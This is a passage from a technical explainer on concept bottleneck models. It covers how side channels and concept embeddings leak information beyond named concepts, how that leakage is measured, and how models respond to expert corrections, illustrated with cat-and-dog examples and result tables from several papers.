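$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

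For each image, the model samples several latent values and raises the probability of each in proportion to how strongly the label predictor favours the correct label when given that value.

Suppose a single latent bit is 1 half the time for every animal, and the label predictor gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 when the bit is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. For a photograph of a cat, samples with a 1 push the probability that the bit is 1 up with strength 0.6, and samples with a 0 push it down with strength 0.4, so it rises overall. For a dog, the strengths are reversed and the probability falls. As the bit becomes more informative, the label predictor learns to rely on it more, until the bit separates cats from dogs. If the label predictor had started with the opposite preference, a 1 would have come to indicate a dog.

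This procedure gives the correct gradient on average, but individual estimates are noisy. Havasi and colleagues chose it because it works well when there are few latent variables.

### Switching the channel off

Some users need every prediction to depend only on named concepts. For them, the model should average over the latent values that usually accompany the predicted concepts, which requires the distribution $p(z \mid c)$. Setting the latent bits to zero would not work, because the cats and dogs model would then label every animal a dog with full confidence.

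That distribution could come from a search through the training data for all images with the same concept values, but the model would have to repeat the search for every prediction. Havasi and colleagues instead train a small network with one hidden layer, which they call an amortization network, to estimate $p(z \mid c)$. To make a prediction without the side channel, the model samples the named concepts from the image, samples the latent ones from this network, and averages the resulting label predictions. For any animal with fur and a tail, the network would give the latent bit a probability of 0.5. The final prediction would be 50% cat and 50% dog, because the two concepts don't distinguish cats from dogs.

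### A score for completeness

Comparing predictions with the channel on and off also gives an estimate of how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

The score is 1 if the image adds nothing to the true concepts, and 0 if the concepts reveal nothing about the label. To estimate it, they use the fact that mutual information is the entropy of the label, $H(y)$, minus the uncertainty that remains. The average log-probability that a model gives the correct label is an estimate of that remaining uncertainty, with a minus sign. This leads to

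$$C \approx \frac{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\gamma(z \mid c)}\, p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big]}{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\, p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big]},$$

where $p_\gamma$ is the amortization network. The numerator infers the latent values from the concepts and the denominator infers them from the image. Both use the true concepts.

In the cats-and-dogs example, the entropy of the label is one bit. Without the channel, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, which is a log-probability of −1 bit, so the numerator and the score are both 0. In the task with three numbers, two of the signs supply half a bit of information about the label, so the numerator is half a bit. If the channel supplies the third sign perfectly, the denominator is one bit and the score is 0.5.

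The estimate can be too high if the channel is poorly trained. If the latent variable learned nothing, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the score would be 1 however incomplete the concepts were. A score well below 1 is therefore more informative than a score near 1.

Debot and Marra point out that a model can also have a high score while relying heavily on its channel. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but a linear label predictor can't compute this rule from them. The model can solve the problem by summing two latent variables, one for "the first but not the second" and one for "the second but not the first". Every prediction then depends on the channel. But the concepts determine both latent variables, so an amortization network could infer them exactly, and the score would be 1. The score measures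 what the concept set contains. A later section covers ways to test how much a model relies on its channel.

### Tests with concepts removed

Havasi and colleagues tested the side channel on incomplete concept sets by withholding concepts from their two datasets. They grouped the hospital concepts by the five vital signs they derive from, and the bird concepts by related attributes such as wing colour, then trained models on increasing numbers of groups. The hospital model had 20 latent concepts and the bird model had 100; larger numbers did not significantly improve accuracy. All the hard models predicted their concepts one after another, so the remaining differences should reflect the missing concepts more than a crude concept predictor.

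With few concept groups, the hard model without a side channel was much less accurate than the soft joint model. Adding the channel closed the gap on both datasets. Switching the channel off returned accuracy to the level of a hard model trained without one.

Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel captures exactly the information that leaks in the soft joint model. The two models' equal accuracy does not establish this, because models can reach the same limit using different information from the same image. The result with the channel switched off is probably more useful. It indicates that the side channel did not make the concept-based part of the model worse, so a user could train the model once and use it with or without the channel.

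Completeness rose with the number of concept groups, as expected. On CUB, it reached 1 before the accuracy of a label predictor given the true concepts stopped rising. Havasi and colleagues explain this with the example of a bird whose belly is hidden in the photograph. Supplying the belly colour helps to identify the species, but the image doesn't show it, so adding the concept can't reduce the information about the species that the image contains and the concepts lack. CUB's species-level concept lists contain many such facts.

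The models here did not put the label into their side channel and ignore corrections, as Koh and colleagues had worried a model might. On the hospital data, models trained with a side channel and only some of the concepts were as accurate after corrections as a model trained on all of them. On CUB, corrections had less effect with only one or two concept groups, but the difference soon disappeared. Training on true concepts probably helps, because the label predictor learns that the named concept values are always right. Jointly trained hybrids can behave very differently, as the next section describes.

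The channel made training slower. On the hospital data, an epoch took 308.7 seconds instead of 173.4, and the model needed 30 epochs instead of 20, so total training time rose from about one hour to two and a half. On CUB, where the large image network accounts for most of the computation, the difference was small.

### A channel that responds to corrections

In most of these designs, correcting a concept does not change the side channel, even when the two conflict. Suppose a blurred photograph produces side-channel values that indicate a gull, and a user then confirms that the bird has talons. The label predictor receives the corrected concept along with side-channel values that still indicate a gull.

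Marcou and colleagues address this by extending the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues. They model the scores of the concepts and of 20 unnamed variables with a single multivariate normal distribution. When a user corrects a concept, the formula that updates the other concepts also updates the unnamed variables, based on their covariance with the corrected concept. For example, confirming that a bird has talons can shift the unnamed variables away from values that indicate a gull.

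The channel recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by reducing the concept sets. With 22 bird concepts, the model reached 68.2%, about 20 points above the hard model and three above the ordinary network. With nine animal concepts, it reached 91.8%, within a point of the ordinary network. On the full concept sets, the channel added less than one point to the stochastic model's accuracy, as expected if the concepts lacked little information that it could supply.

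The model also combined information from the named concepts and the channel. After a user had corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy exceeded 90%, whereas a linear classifier with the same true concepts and no side channel reached 84.9%. But with 500 unnamed variables in the channel instead of 20, corrections had almost no effect on accuracy unless training included an intervention loss, which penalises wrong labels after all concepts have been set to their true values.

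It isn't clear how much updating the latent variables during corrections contributes, because the main comparisons vary the size of the channel and the training loss but never hold those variables fixed. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be small. Talons and the latent variables for a hawk may often occur together across photographs, yet have little covariance within the distribution the model predicts for any single photograph. Confirming the talons would then barely change the latent values.

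## Concept embedding models and the information their vectors carry

A side channel keeps its extra information separate from the named concepts, so the label predictor can come to rely on the channel and stop responding to corrections. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the extra information inside the concepts. It represents each concept by a vector of several numbers, called an embedding, which has room for details that the concept's name doesn't cover. Correcting a concept changes its whole vector, so the correction influences the label more than changing one number among many would.

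### Two vectors for every concept

The model processes a photograph in five steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of features, $h$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn these features into two vectors of $m$ numbers each. The vector $\hat{c}_i^+$ represents the concept as present and $\hat{c}_i^-$ represents it as absent.
3. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both vectors and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present.
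4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability. It starts from the "absent" vector and moves a fraction $\hat{p}_i$ of the way to the "present" one: $$\hat{c}_i = \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\,\big(\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-\big).$$
5. It joins the mixed vectors of all concepts end to end and passes them to a linear label predictor.

The bird model used vectors of 16 numbers, so its 112 concepts filled a bottleneck of 1,792 numbers. It trained jointly on the label loss plus a weighted concept loss, which applies only to the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$. As long as each concept's two vectors yield the right probability, they can contain anything else that helps predict the label.

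Correcting a concept replaces its mixed vector with one of the two vectors that make up the mixture. Suppose the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, so its mixed vector is 10% $\hat{c}_i^+$ and 90% $\hat{c}_i^-$. If an expert who knows that the concept is present sets the probability to 1, the label predictor receives $\hat{c}_i^+$ alone.

To prepare the model for this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random interventions to its training, a method they call RandInt. In each training example, each concept's predicted probability has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true value. If it is replaced and the concept is present, $\hat{c}_i^-$ drops out of the mixture, and the label loss for that example adjusts only $\hat{c}_i^+$. The model is thus trained to predict the label from the vector that a correct user would select. Higher replacement rates improved the response to corrections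 little further and slightly lowered accuracy without corrections.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The 2022 experiments compared the concept embedding model with hard, soft and hybrid ones, all jointly trained and all with a linear label predictor. The hybrid had one named neuron per concept and enough unnamed neurons to make its bottleneck the same size as the embedding model's. On CUB, it had 112 named neurons and 1,680 unnamed ones.

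Three of the five tasks are synthetic. In XOR, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. In the trigonometric task, the label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the relevant concepts are the signs of those numbers. In Dot, the label is whether two hidden vectors point in roughly the same direction, but the concepts only compare each vector with a fixed reference vector. The CelebA task uses eight facial attributes, six of which serve as concepts. The label is the combination of all eight, which makes 256 classes.

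| Model | XOR | Trigonometric | Dot | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.0% | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Soft, joint | 51.4% | 98.4% | 48.2% | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Hybrid | 99.2% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 99.2% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 73.4% | 26.8% |

The embedding model matched or beat the ordinary network in almost every case, and average concept accuracy was similar across the concept models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore argued that their design avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

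A little algebra shows what the vectors must be doing. Suppose that $\hat{c}_i^+$ and $\hat{c}_i^-$ were the same for every image. If $w_i$ holds the label predictor's weights for concept $i$, the concept would contribute

$$w_i \cdot \hat{c}_i = w_i \cdot \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\, w_i \cdot (\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-)$$

to a label's score. This is a constant plus a multiple of $\hat{p}_i$, which is exactly what a linear label predictor computes from an ordinary soft concept. Longer vectors would therefore add nothing. They can improve on a soft model only if they differ between images that have the same concept probabilities, and so contain information beyond those probabilities.

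XOR is an especially clear example because its concept set is complete. The soft model fails because no linear predictor can compute the label from the two true concepts. The embedding model succeeds because its vectors already encode the label, or something close to it. A label predictor with one hidden layer could solve the task from the true concepts without any leakage.

In the trigonometric task, the soft model leaked information even with only one number per concept. The true concepts allow about 75% accuracy, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' task with one sign missing. The soft model reached 98.4%, presumably because its probabilities also reflected how far each hidden number was from zero.

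The advantage on CUB is also smaller than the table suggests. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison, and the embedding model reached 79.0%. A jointly trained soft model reached 75.0% with probabilities in its bottleneck but 78.2% with raw scores.

### Fewer concepts, same accuracy

In another 2022 experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a random 28 of the 112 bird concepts. The embedding model still identified species with 76.8% accuracy, almost the same as before. They presented this as an advantage, since annotations are expensive. The pattern persists with up to 90% of the concepts removed, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats it as evidence that the model owes its accuracy to leaked information.

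Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then used linear classifiers to predict the 84 missing concepts from the bottleneck. Accuracy was 94.3% for the embedding model and 91.8% for the hybrid. They took this to mean that embeddings are more interpretable, but it equally shows that vectors named after 28 concepts contain a lot of information about others. A vector that encodes the species would produce the same result, because the species determines every concept in this version of CUB. Their plots support this reading, since the vectors for "has white wings" lie close together for birds of the same species.

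Their measure of interpretability, the concept alignment score, has a similar problem. It groups images by their representation of a concept and checks whether images in the same group share the concept's true value. On CUB, the embedding model scored 86.1 out of 100 and the soft model 80.8, but an ordinary network trained without concepts scored 82.1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested this happens because many bird concepts occur only in particular species, so a representation that groups images by species also groups them by concept. A high score on CUB can therefore result from encoding the label.

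### How the models responded to corrections

The hybrid model was accurate without corrections, but correcting its concepts had little effect on its predictions, and after several corrections even the soft and hard models were more accurate. Its label predictor could still predict the species from 1,680 neurons that the corrections did not change. Passing on raw concept scores instead of probabilities didn't help, and random interventions during training did not close the gap with the embedding model.

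The embedding model improved steadily as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected its concepts in random order, but it improved far less when trained without random interventions. Training with random interventions helped soft models slightly on CUB and made them worse on CelebA. Replacing a soft concept's value with the true one removes any leaked information it carried, so when the concept set is incomplete, the label predictor learns to rely less on each concept. In an embedding model, the replacement selects a vector that the label loss can still adjust.

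On CUB, independently trained soft models were more accurate than embedding models once enough concepts had been set to their correct values, but the soft models' accuracy fell quickly when concepts were set to wrong values. On CelebA, whose concept set is incomplete, correct values improved the soft models only slightly, and the embedding model was much more accurate.

### Why a correction leaves the leak in place

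In the cats and dogs example, setting a soft model's fur score to 1 erased the species information encoded in that score and changed the prediction from dog to cat. An embedding model can encode the same information in its vectors, where corrections don't change it.

Let each concept have vectors of two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the species:

| Animal | Fur present, $\hat{c}^+$ | Fur absent, $\hat{c}^-$ | Mixed vector at $\hat{p} = 0.8$ | After setting fur to 1 | After wrongly setting fur to 0 |
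|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.8, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The image network computes both vectors from the photograph, so both can encode the species. Correcting a concept selects one of the vectors but leaves the second number unchanged. The label predictor can therefore use that number to classify every animal correctly, whichever concepts are corrected, even though the two true concepts alone allow only 50% accuracy.

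This helps a user who wants the right label, because a true correction no longer causes an error. But it also removes a sign of leakage, since accuracy stays at 100% under correction instead of falling, as it can in a leaky soft model. The intervention score, which uses a label predictor trained on true concepts as its baseline, would be 50% minus 100%, and this negative score looks better than the zero of a clean model.

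The 2022 experiments also included deliberately wrong corrections, and the embedding model lost little accuracy when given a few of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that even the wrong vector carries information about the task, as in the last column of the table.

### Scores that try to measure the leak

Neither accuracy nor the response to corrections reliably shows what information concept representations carry, so researchers have tried to measure it directly, though their scores measure different things.

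The oracle impurity score (OIS) asks how well one concept's representation predicts other concepts. For each pair $i, j$, a small neural network learns to predict the true concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$, and $\pi_{ij}(\hat{c}, c)$ is its AUC. A second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, contains the corresponding values for the true concepts. The score is the overall size of the difference between the matrices:

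$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c)\big\|_F.$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factor in front keeps the score between 0 and 1. Squaring discards the sign, so the score also rises when a representation predicts another concept less well than it should. Random variation in the small networks' training raises it too. These effects may partly explain why *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measured clearly positive scores even for hard, independently trained models, some as high as those of soft models with substantial leakage. The OIS also misses information about the label that no other concept shares. For the cats and dogs, both concepts are constant, so there is no variation to predict.

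That paper proposes two scores based on mutual information. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the excess information that a predicted concept holds about the label, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to a pair of concepts. If $N(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ is their mutual information relative to their entropies, the score is

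$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

Averaging over concepts or pairs gives a score for the whole model. In the original cats and dogs example, where one bit leaks through each score, the CTL is 1.

Both scores were close to zero for hard models. Across soft models on eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the harm leakage caused under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and the OIS's ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. On CUB, the correlations were 0.72 for CTL and 0.44 for the OIS. This supports CTL as a measure of harmful leakage, but it is weaker evidence that CTL measures leakage that survives corrections harmlessly, because the comparison score doesn't detect that kind.

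CTL measures one concept at a time and ICL measures pairs, so both can miss information encoded jointly in several concepts. Suppose that cats get the scores (0.9, 0.9) or (0.8, 0.8) with equal probability, and dogs get (0.9, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.9). Neither score alone carries information about the species, and the two scores are independent. CTL is therefore zero and ICL detects no dependence, even though the two scores together determine the species.

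The estimator in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* would find this code because it considers all the concepts together. It defines leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known, minus what remains after adding the predicted ones. To estimate the two terms, one trains a classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and uses the log-probabilities they give the correct label, as in Havasi and colleagues' completeness score. For the two-score code, the first classifier can only guess, which leaves one bit, and the second can be certain. The estimate is one bit.

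The leakage estimate is too low if the classifier that receives both sets of concepts can't decode the leak, and too high if the classifier that receives only true concepts fails to learn how they determine the label. The paper's tests used artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, 50 or 200 concepts, and 500 to 10,000 examples. Estimates generally fell as leakage did. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most stable results. Some estimates in the smallest settings were below zero, although true mutual information can't be negative.

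The baseline matters as much as the classifier. On the full set of CUB concepts, $H(y \mid c)$ is already zero, so this measure can't detect leakage. CTL can still detect it because it compares each predicted concept with its own true value, and one concept reveals little about the species.

### High leakage behind good results

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* also examined concept embedding models, but it could not use CTL on their vectors because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a 16-number vector would mix that bias with the leakage. The paper instead divides the information each mixed vector holds about the label by the label's entropy, averages the result over concepts, and compares this average between models.

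The measured label information in the vectors rose and fell with label accuracy across models and datasets, but not with concept accuracy. Without a baseline, this measurement includes information that the concept legitimately provides, so it does not measure leakage alone. But legitimate information should increase as the concepts become more accurate, so the missing relation with concept accuracy suggests that most of the variation comes from something else.

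Raising the weight on the concept loss reduces leakage in soft models, at least up to a point, but it did not help in embedding models, where it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. Some of the added information about other concepts is legitimate when the concepts are correlated. The same change lowered CTL and ICL when the paper computed them on the predicted probabilities, which are the part of the model that a user reads. An audit of those probabilities would therefore suggest that leakage was falling, even though the vectors that determine the label held more information about other concepts.

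The paper identifies another effect, which it calls alignment leakage. A vector is aligned if it matches the truth, so for an animal with fur, $\hat{c}^+$ is aligned and $\hat{c}^-$ is not. Random interventions train the label predictor on aligned vectors, so training favors storing more label information in them. Suppose that for fur, $\hat{c}^+$ is (1, 1) for a cat and (1, −1) for a dog, while $\hat{c}^-$ is (0, 0) for both. At a fur probability of 0.6, the mixed vector for the cat is (0.6, 0.6). Setting fur to 1 changes it to (1, 1), which strengthens the evidence for a cat even though cats and dogs both have fur. The added evidence comes from the model's own prediction of the species, which was already encoded in $\hat{c}^+$, and not from the user's correction.

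The alignment score measures how much more information about the label the aligned vectors carry than the unaligned ones. It was clearly above zero on CUB and on a synthetic dataset, and higher with more frequent random interventions and stronger concept supervision. It showed no effect on three other datasets, so alignment leakage can't generally explain why embedding models respond well to corrections. Where alignment leakage occurs, rising accuracy under correction is poor evidence that the label depends on the concepts' meaning. Some embedding models with severe leakage had an intervention score of zero, the same as a model without leakage.

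### Training a model to receive corrections

In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that random interventions give a model no particular reason to improve as it receives more of them. Their intervention-aware version starts each training simulation by giving each concept a 25% chance of being correct, then simulates a series of up to six corrections. It computes the label loss before and after the series and weights the second loss by $1.1^T$, where $T$ is the number of corrections, so a mistake after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as one before them.

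A small network chooses which concept to correct next. It learns to imitate an ideal policy that selects the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of the correct label. The ideal policy requires the correct label, which is available only in training, but the small network does not, so it can also suggest concepts for a real user to correct.

The next table gives label accuracy before any corrections, after correcting a quarter of the groups of related bird concepts, and after correcting every concept. The ranges in the last row cover three settings of the intervention-aware loss.

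| Model | CUB | CUB, a quarter of the groups | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 60.3% → 99.0% | 44.8% → 69.5% | 24.3% → 29.4% |
| Soft, joint, probabilities | 75.0% → 96.4% | 59.7% → 76.7% | 24.2% → 29.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 79.0% → 96.8% | 75.5% → 91.5% | 31.0% → 48.1% |
| Intervention-aware embeddings | 76.2–78.0% → 99.9% | 70.4–74.7% → 96.5% | 30.7–38.1% → 70.0% |

On CelebA, the soft models stop improving at about 30% accuracy, which is roughly what the six true attributes allow. The intervention-aware model reaches 70.0% with the same six attributes, so its vectors must supply much of the information about the other two. This is the best argument for leaving leaked information in place, because the user can correct the six named attributes while the vectors still carry evidence from the image about the two unnamed ones.

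The advantage is much smaller on the full bird set, where the independent soft model reaches 99.0% with a label predictor that uses only the true concepts. But it needs many corrections to reach that accuracy. With a quarter of the concept groups corrected in random order, it reached 80.0%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary embeddings and 88.5% for the intervention-aware model. When the small network set the order, the intervention-aware model reached 94.1%.

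Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspected that leakage contributes to these results, and measured it with the OIS. On CUB, the score was 0.21 for the soft model with probabilities, 0.43 for ordinary embeddings and 0.46 for the intervention-aware version. On CelebA, the scores were 0.30, 0.41 and 0.51. They concluded that leakage may sometimes be a healthy by-product of more expressive concepts, a view that Espinosa Zarlenga defended more fully in 2026. They called their study preliminary and warned that the concepts may become harder to interpret.

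The scores alone only weakly support that conclusion. The intervention-aware model had a higher OIS than ordinary embeddings on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the reduced bird set, its score was lower (0.39 against 0.42), yet corrections improved the model more. In addition, the OIS measures information about other concepts, while the benefit on CelebA comes from attributes that have no concept.

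Applying the same training to soft models provides a better argument. It brought no improvement when the bottleneck held probabilities. With raw scores, the model did better after many corrections, but its results varied greatly between runs, and after only a few corrections it remained far behind the embedding version. The training therefore seems to work partly because the vector still depends on the image after a correction. The vector could help because it carries leaked information or because the label loss can still adjust it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

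The intervention-aware model was also much more sensitive to wrong corrections. A few deliberate ones sharply reduced its accuracy, especially when the small network selected the concepts. Alignment leakage would produce this pattern. In the example with fur vectors of (1, 1) and (0, 0), wrongly setting fur to 0 removes the evidence for a cat. An ordinary embedding model would lose less accuracy because its unaligned vectors still hold some label information.

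### When leaked information turns poisonous

All of these results use test images that resemble the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies test images that don't, such as noisy X-rays. A radiologist may still be able to read a noisy X-ray and correct the model's concept predictions, so corrections should be most useful when the model's own predictions are poor.

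In a plain soft model, a corrected concept becomes a constant, such as 1 for "present", whatever the image looks like. Once the user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clear one, so accuracy is the same for both.

Correcting a concept in an embedding model selects one of two vectors that the network has computed from the noisy image. Suppose a dog's fur vector should be (1, −1), but noise changes it to (1, 0.7), so the second number is now evidence for a cat. Setting fur to 1 selects that vector and keeps the false evidence. Correcting the tail selects another vector that noise has changed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

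In a task with incomplete concepts, the embedding model was significantly less accurate on images with subtle random noise than on ordinary ones after every concept was corrected. The plain model had no such gap. A plot of the embedding model's bottleneck for bird photographs explains the difference, because the noisy and ordinary images formed separate clusters before any corrections and remained separate after all of them. Side channels have the same weakness if corrections leave them unchanged.

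The paper turns this into a requirement, *bounded intervenability*. For any test data and any set $S$ of corrected concepts, a model should give the correct label at least as much probability, on average, as the best possible predictor that knows only those concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\hat{p}(y \mid x, c_S)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[p(y \mid c_S)\big].$$

The image should never make the prediction worse than it would be from the corrected concepts alone. This conflicts with the aim of matching an ordinary network when concepts are missing, which requires information from the image to reach the label predictor after a correction.

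### A residual that fades with uncertainty

The paper's solution, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model or MixCEM, separates each vector into a part that is the same for all images and a part that depends on the image. For the vector that represents a concept as present,

$$\hat{c}_i^+ = \bar{c}_i^+ + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^+(x),$$

and the vector for "absent" has the same form. The global vector $\bar{c}_i^+$ stays fixed after training. The residual $r_i^+(x)$ is a linear function of the image features, and any information beyond the concept has to pass through it. $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 when the model is completely unsure and 0 when it is certain.

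The multiplier relies on the embedding model's concept predictions being much less certain than usual on the noisy bird photographs. It keeps 92% of the residual at a concept probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Once the residual is gone, a correction selects a global vector, which works like the constant in a plain model. This protects the user only if the multiplier keeps using the original prediction, because a corrected concept has no uncertainty left.

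Neural networks are often overconfident, so the concept probabilities are adjusted after training with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to make them match how often the concepts are present.

For the noisy dog, suppose the global fur vector is (1, 0) and the damaged residual is (0, 0.7). If the noise lowers the fur probability to 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 and only 3% of the residual remains. Setting fur to 1 then gives (1, 0.02), which no longer carries strong false evidence about the species but is almost neutral between cat and dog.

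Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM significantly outperformed strong baselines on ordinary and shifted images, with and without corrections. This held for complete and incomplete concept sets.

MixCEM limits leakage only when its concept predictions are uncertain. If an unfamiliar image produces a confident prediction, almost the whole residual gets through, and good calibration on familiar images may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The multiplier can also shrink a residual that could have helped. For example, if a bird is photographed from behind, its belly colour may be uncertain even though the rest of the photograph is clear. On ordinary images with confident predictions, MixCEM leaks by design, and a user still can't tell from the concept probabilities what the residuals contain.

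## Is a declared side channel more honest than leaky concepts?

Unlike a concept embedding, a declared side channel keeps its extra information in variables that nobody has given a concept's name. Whether this makes a model more honest depends on what its users can find out. That comes down to three questions, all of which researchers can test:

- Does each displayed concept mean what its name says?
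- Does the model report how much of a prediction came from something other than the concepts?
- Can a user remove that other part and recompute the prediction?

The soft model in the original cats and dogs example does badly on all of them. Its fur score encodes the species, nothing in its output reveals this, and the score has no separate part a user could delete. A hard model with a declared species bit can do much better. Its fur and tail values can keep their ordinary meanings, and a user can switch the bit off and see the prediction become a guess.

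However, declaring the channel doesn't guarantee any of this. A side channel can duplicate the concepts, so that correcting them has little effect on the prediction. A screen that lists only fur and tail also leaves out the species bit, just as it left out the leak.

### Setting concepts to wrong values

If a concept set is complete, a side channel has no label information to add to the true concepts. If the model still predicts the right label when given wrong values for all the concepts, the label information must have come from the side channel, so the channel duplicates what the concepts should supply.

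Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) applied this test in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. As in Havasi and colleagues' design, they trained the label predictor on true concepts and used the label loss to adjust the side channel but not the named concepts. After training, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, and then with those of another, randomly chosen image. In a separate test, they put random values into the side channel.

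They compared an unrestricted channel with three ways of discouraging duplication:

- *Decorrelation* adds a penalty to the training loss. For a batch of $b$ images with concept values $C$ and channel values $R$, the penalty is $\sum_{i \neq j} \big(\tfrac{1}{b} C^\top R\big)_{ij}^2$, which grows when concepts and channel variables rise and fall together. As printed, the formula skips pairs with the same number, such as concept 3 and channel variable 3, so a variable could still copy one concept.
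- *Whitening* passes the concept and channel values through a layer that makes them less correlated with each other.
- *A mutual information penalty* uses a helper network $q$ that learns to predict the channel values $r$ from the concepts $c$. The penalty is $$\mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(r)}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big].$$ The left-hand average pairs each image's concepts with its own channel values, and the right-hand one pairs them with values from other images. If the channel contains nothing about the concepts, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

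Mutual information also captures dependence that correlation misses. Suppose a channel variable is 0 for animals without fur and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for animals with fur. Its average is 0 in both cases, so its correlation with fur is zero, but its absolute value shows whether the animal has fur.

The table shows label accuracy for two concept sets that Zabounidis and colleagues treat as complete: the species-level bird concepts of CUB and the ten clinical concepts of the knee X-rays.

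| Side channel | Birds, predicted concepts | Birds, true concepts | Birds, wrong concepts | Knees, predicted concepts | Knees, true concepts | Knees, wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 2% | 69% | 96% | 39% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 93% | 75% | 72% | 78% | 67% |
| Decorrelated | 79% | 94% | 61% | 72% | 82% | 56% |
| Whitened | 79% | 96% | 60% | 71% | 90% | 38% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 67% | 94% | 40% |

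The bird model with an unrestricted channel identifies species almost entirely from the channel, even though the 112 concepts determine the species. It still identifies 75% of the birds when it receives another bird's concepts, but its accuracy drops to 4% when the channel contains random values. Corrections raise its accuracy from 79% to 93%, which makes it seem to respond well to them.

Successful corrections can't rule this out. The whitened and mutual information models both reach 96% with true bird concepts, but with wrong ones the whitened model scores 60% and the mutual information model 19%. In their main experiments, Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy only with true corrections. Their results show that concepts can still affect predictions when the channel is present, but not that the channel avoids duplicating them.

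On the knee X-rays, duplication makes corrections less effective. An unrestricted channel raises accuracy by three points before corrections, but if a radiologist corrects all ten concepts, the model reaches only 78%, compared with 96% for the model without a channel. The mutual information penalty raises accuracy after corrections to 94%, but the model is then slightly less accurate before corrections than the one without a channel.

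The knee results also show why the random-channel test is useful. With wrong concepts, the whitened and mutual information models score about the same (38% and 40%). With random channel values, they score 56% and 66%, compared with 69% for the model with no channel. The whitened model therefore still depends more than the mutual information model on a channel it shouldn't need.

### Channels that add what the concepts lack

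A side channel makes more sense when the concepts are incomplete. Zabounidis and colleagues used 20 broad categories as concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Each category contains five classes, so a model that knows only the true category can be right at most 20% of the time. Ideally, the channel would indicate which of the five classes the image shows and leave the category to the concepts.

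| Side channel | Predicted category | True category | Wrong category | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Unrestricted | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

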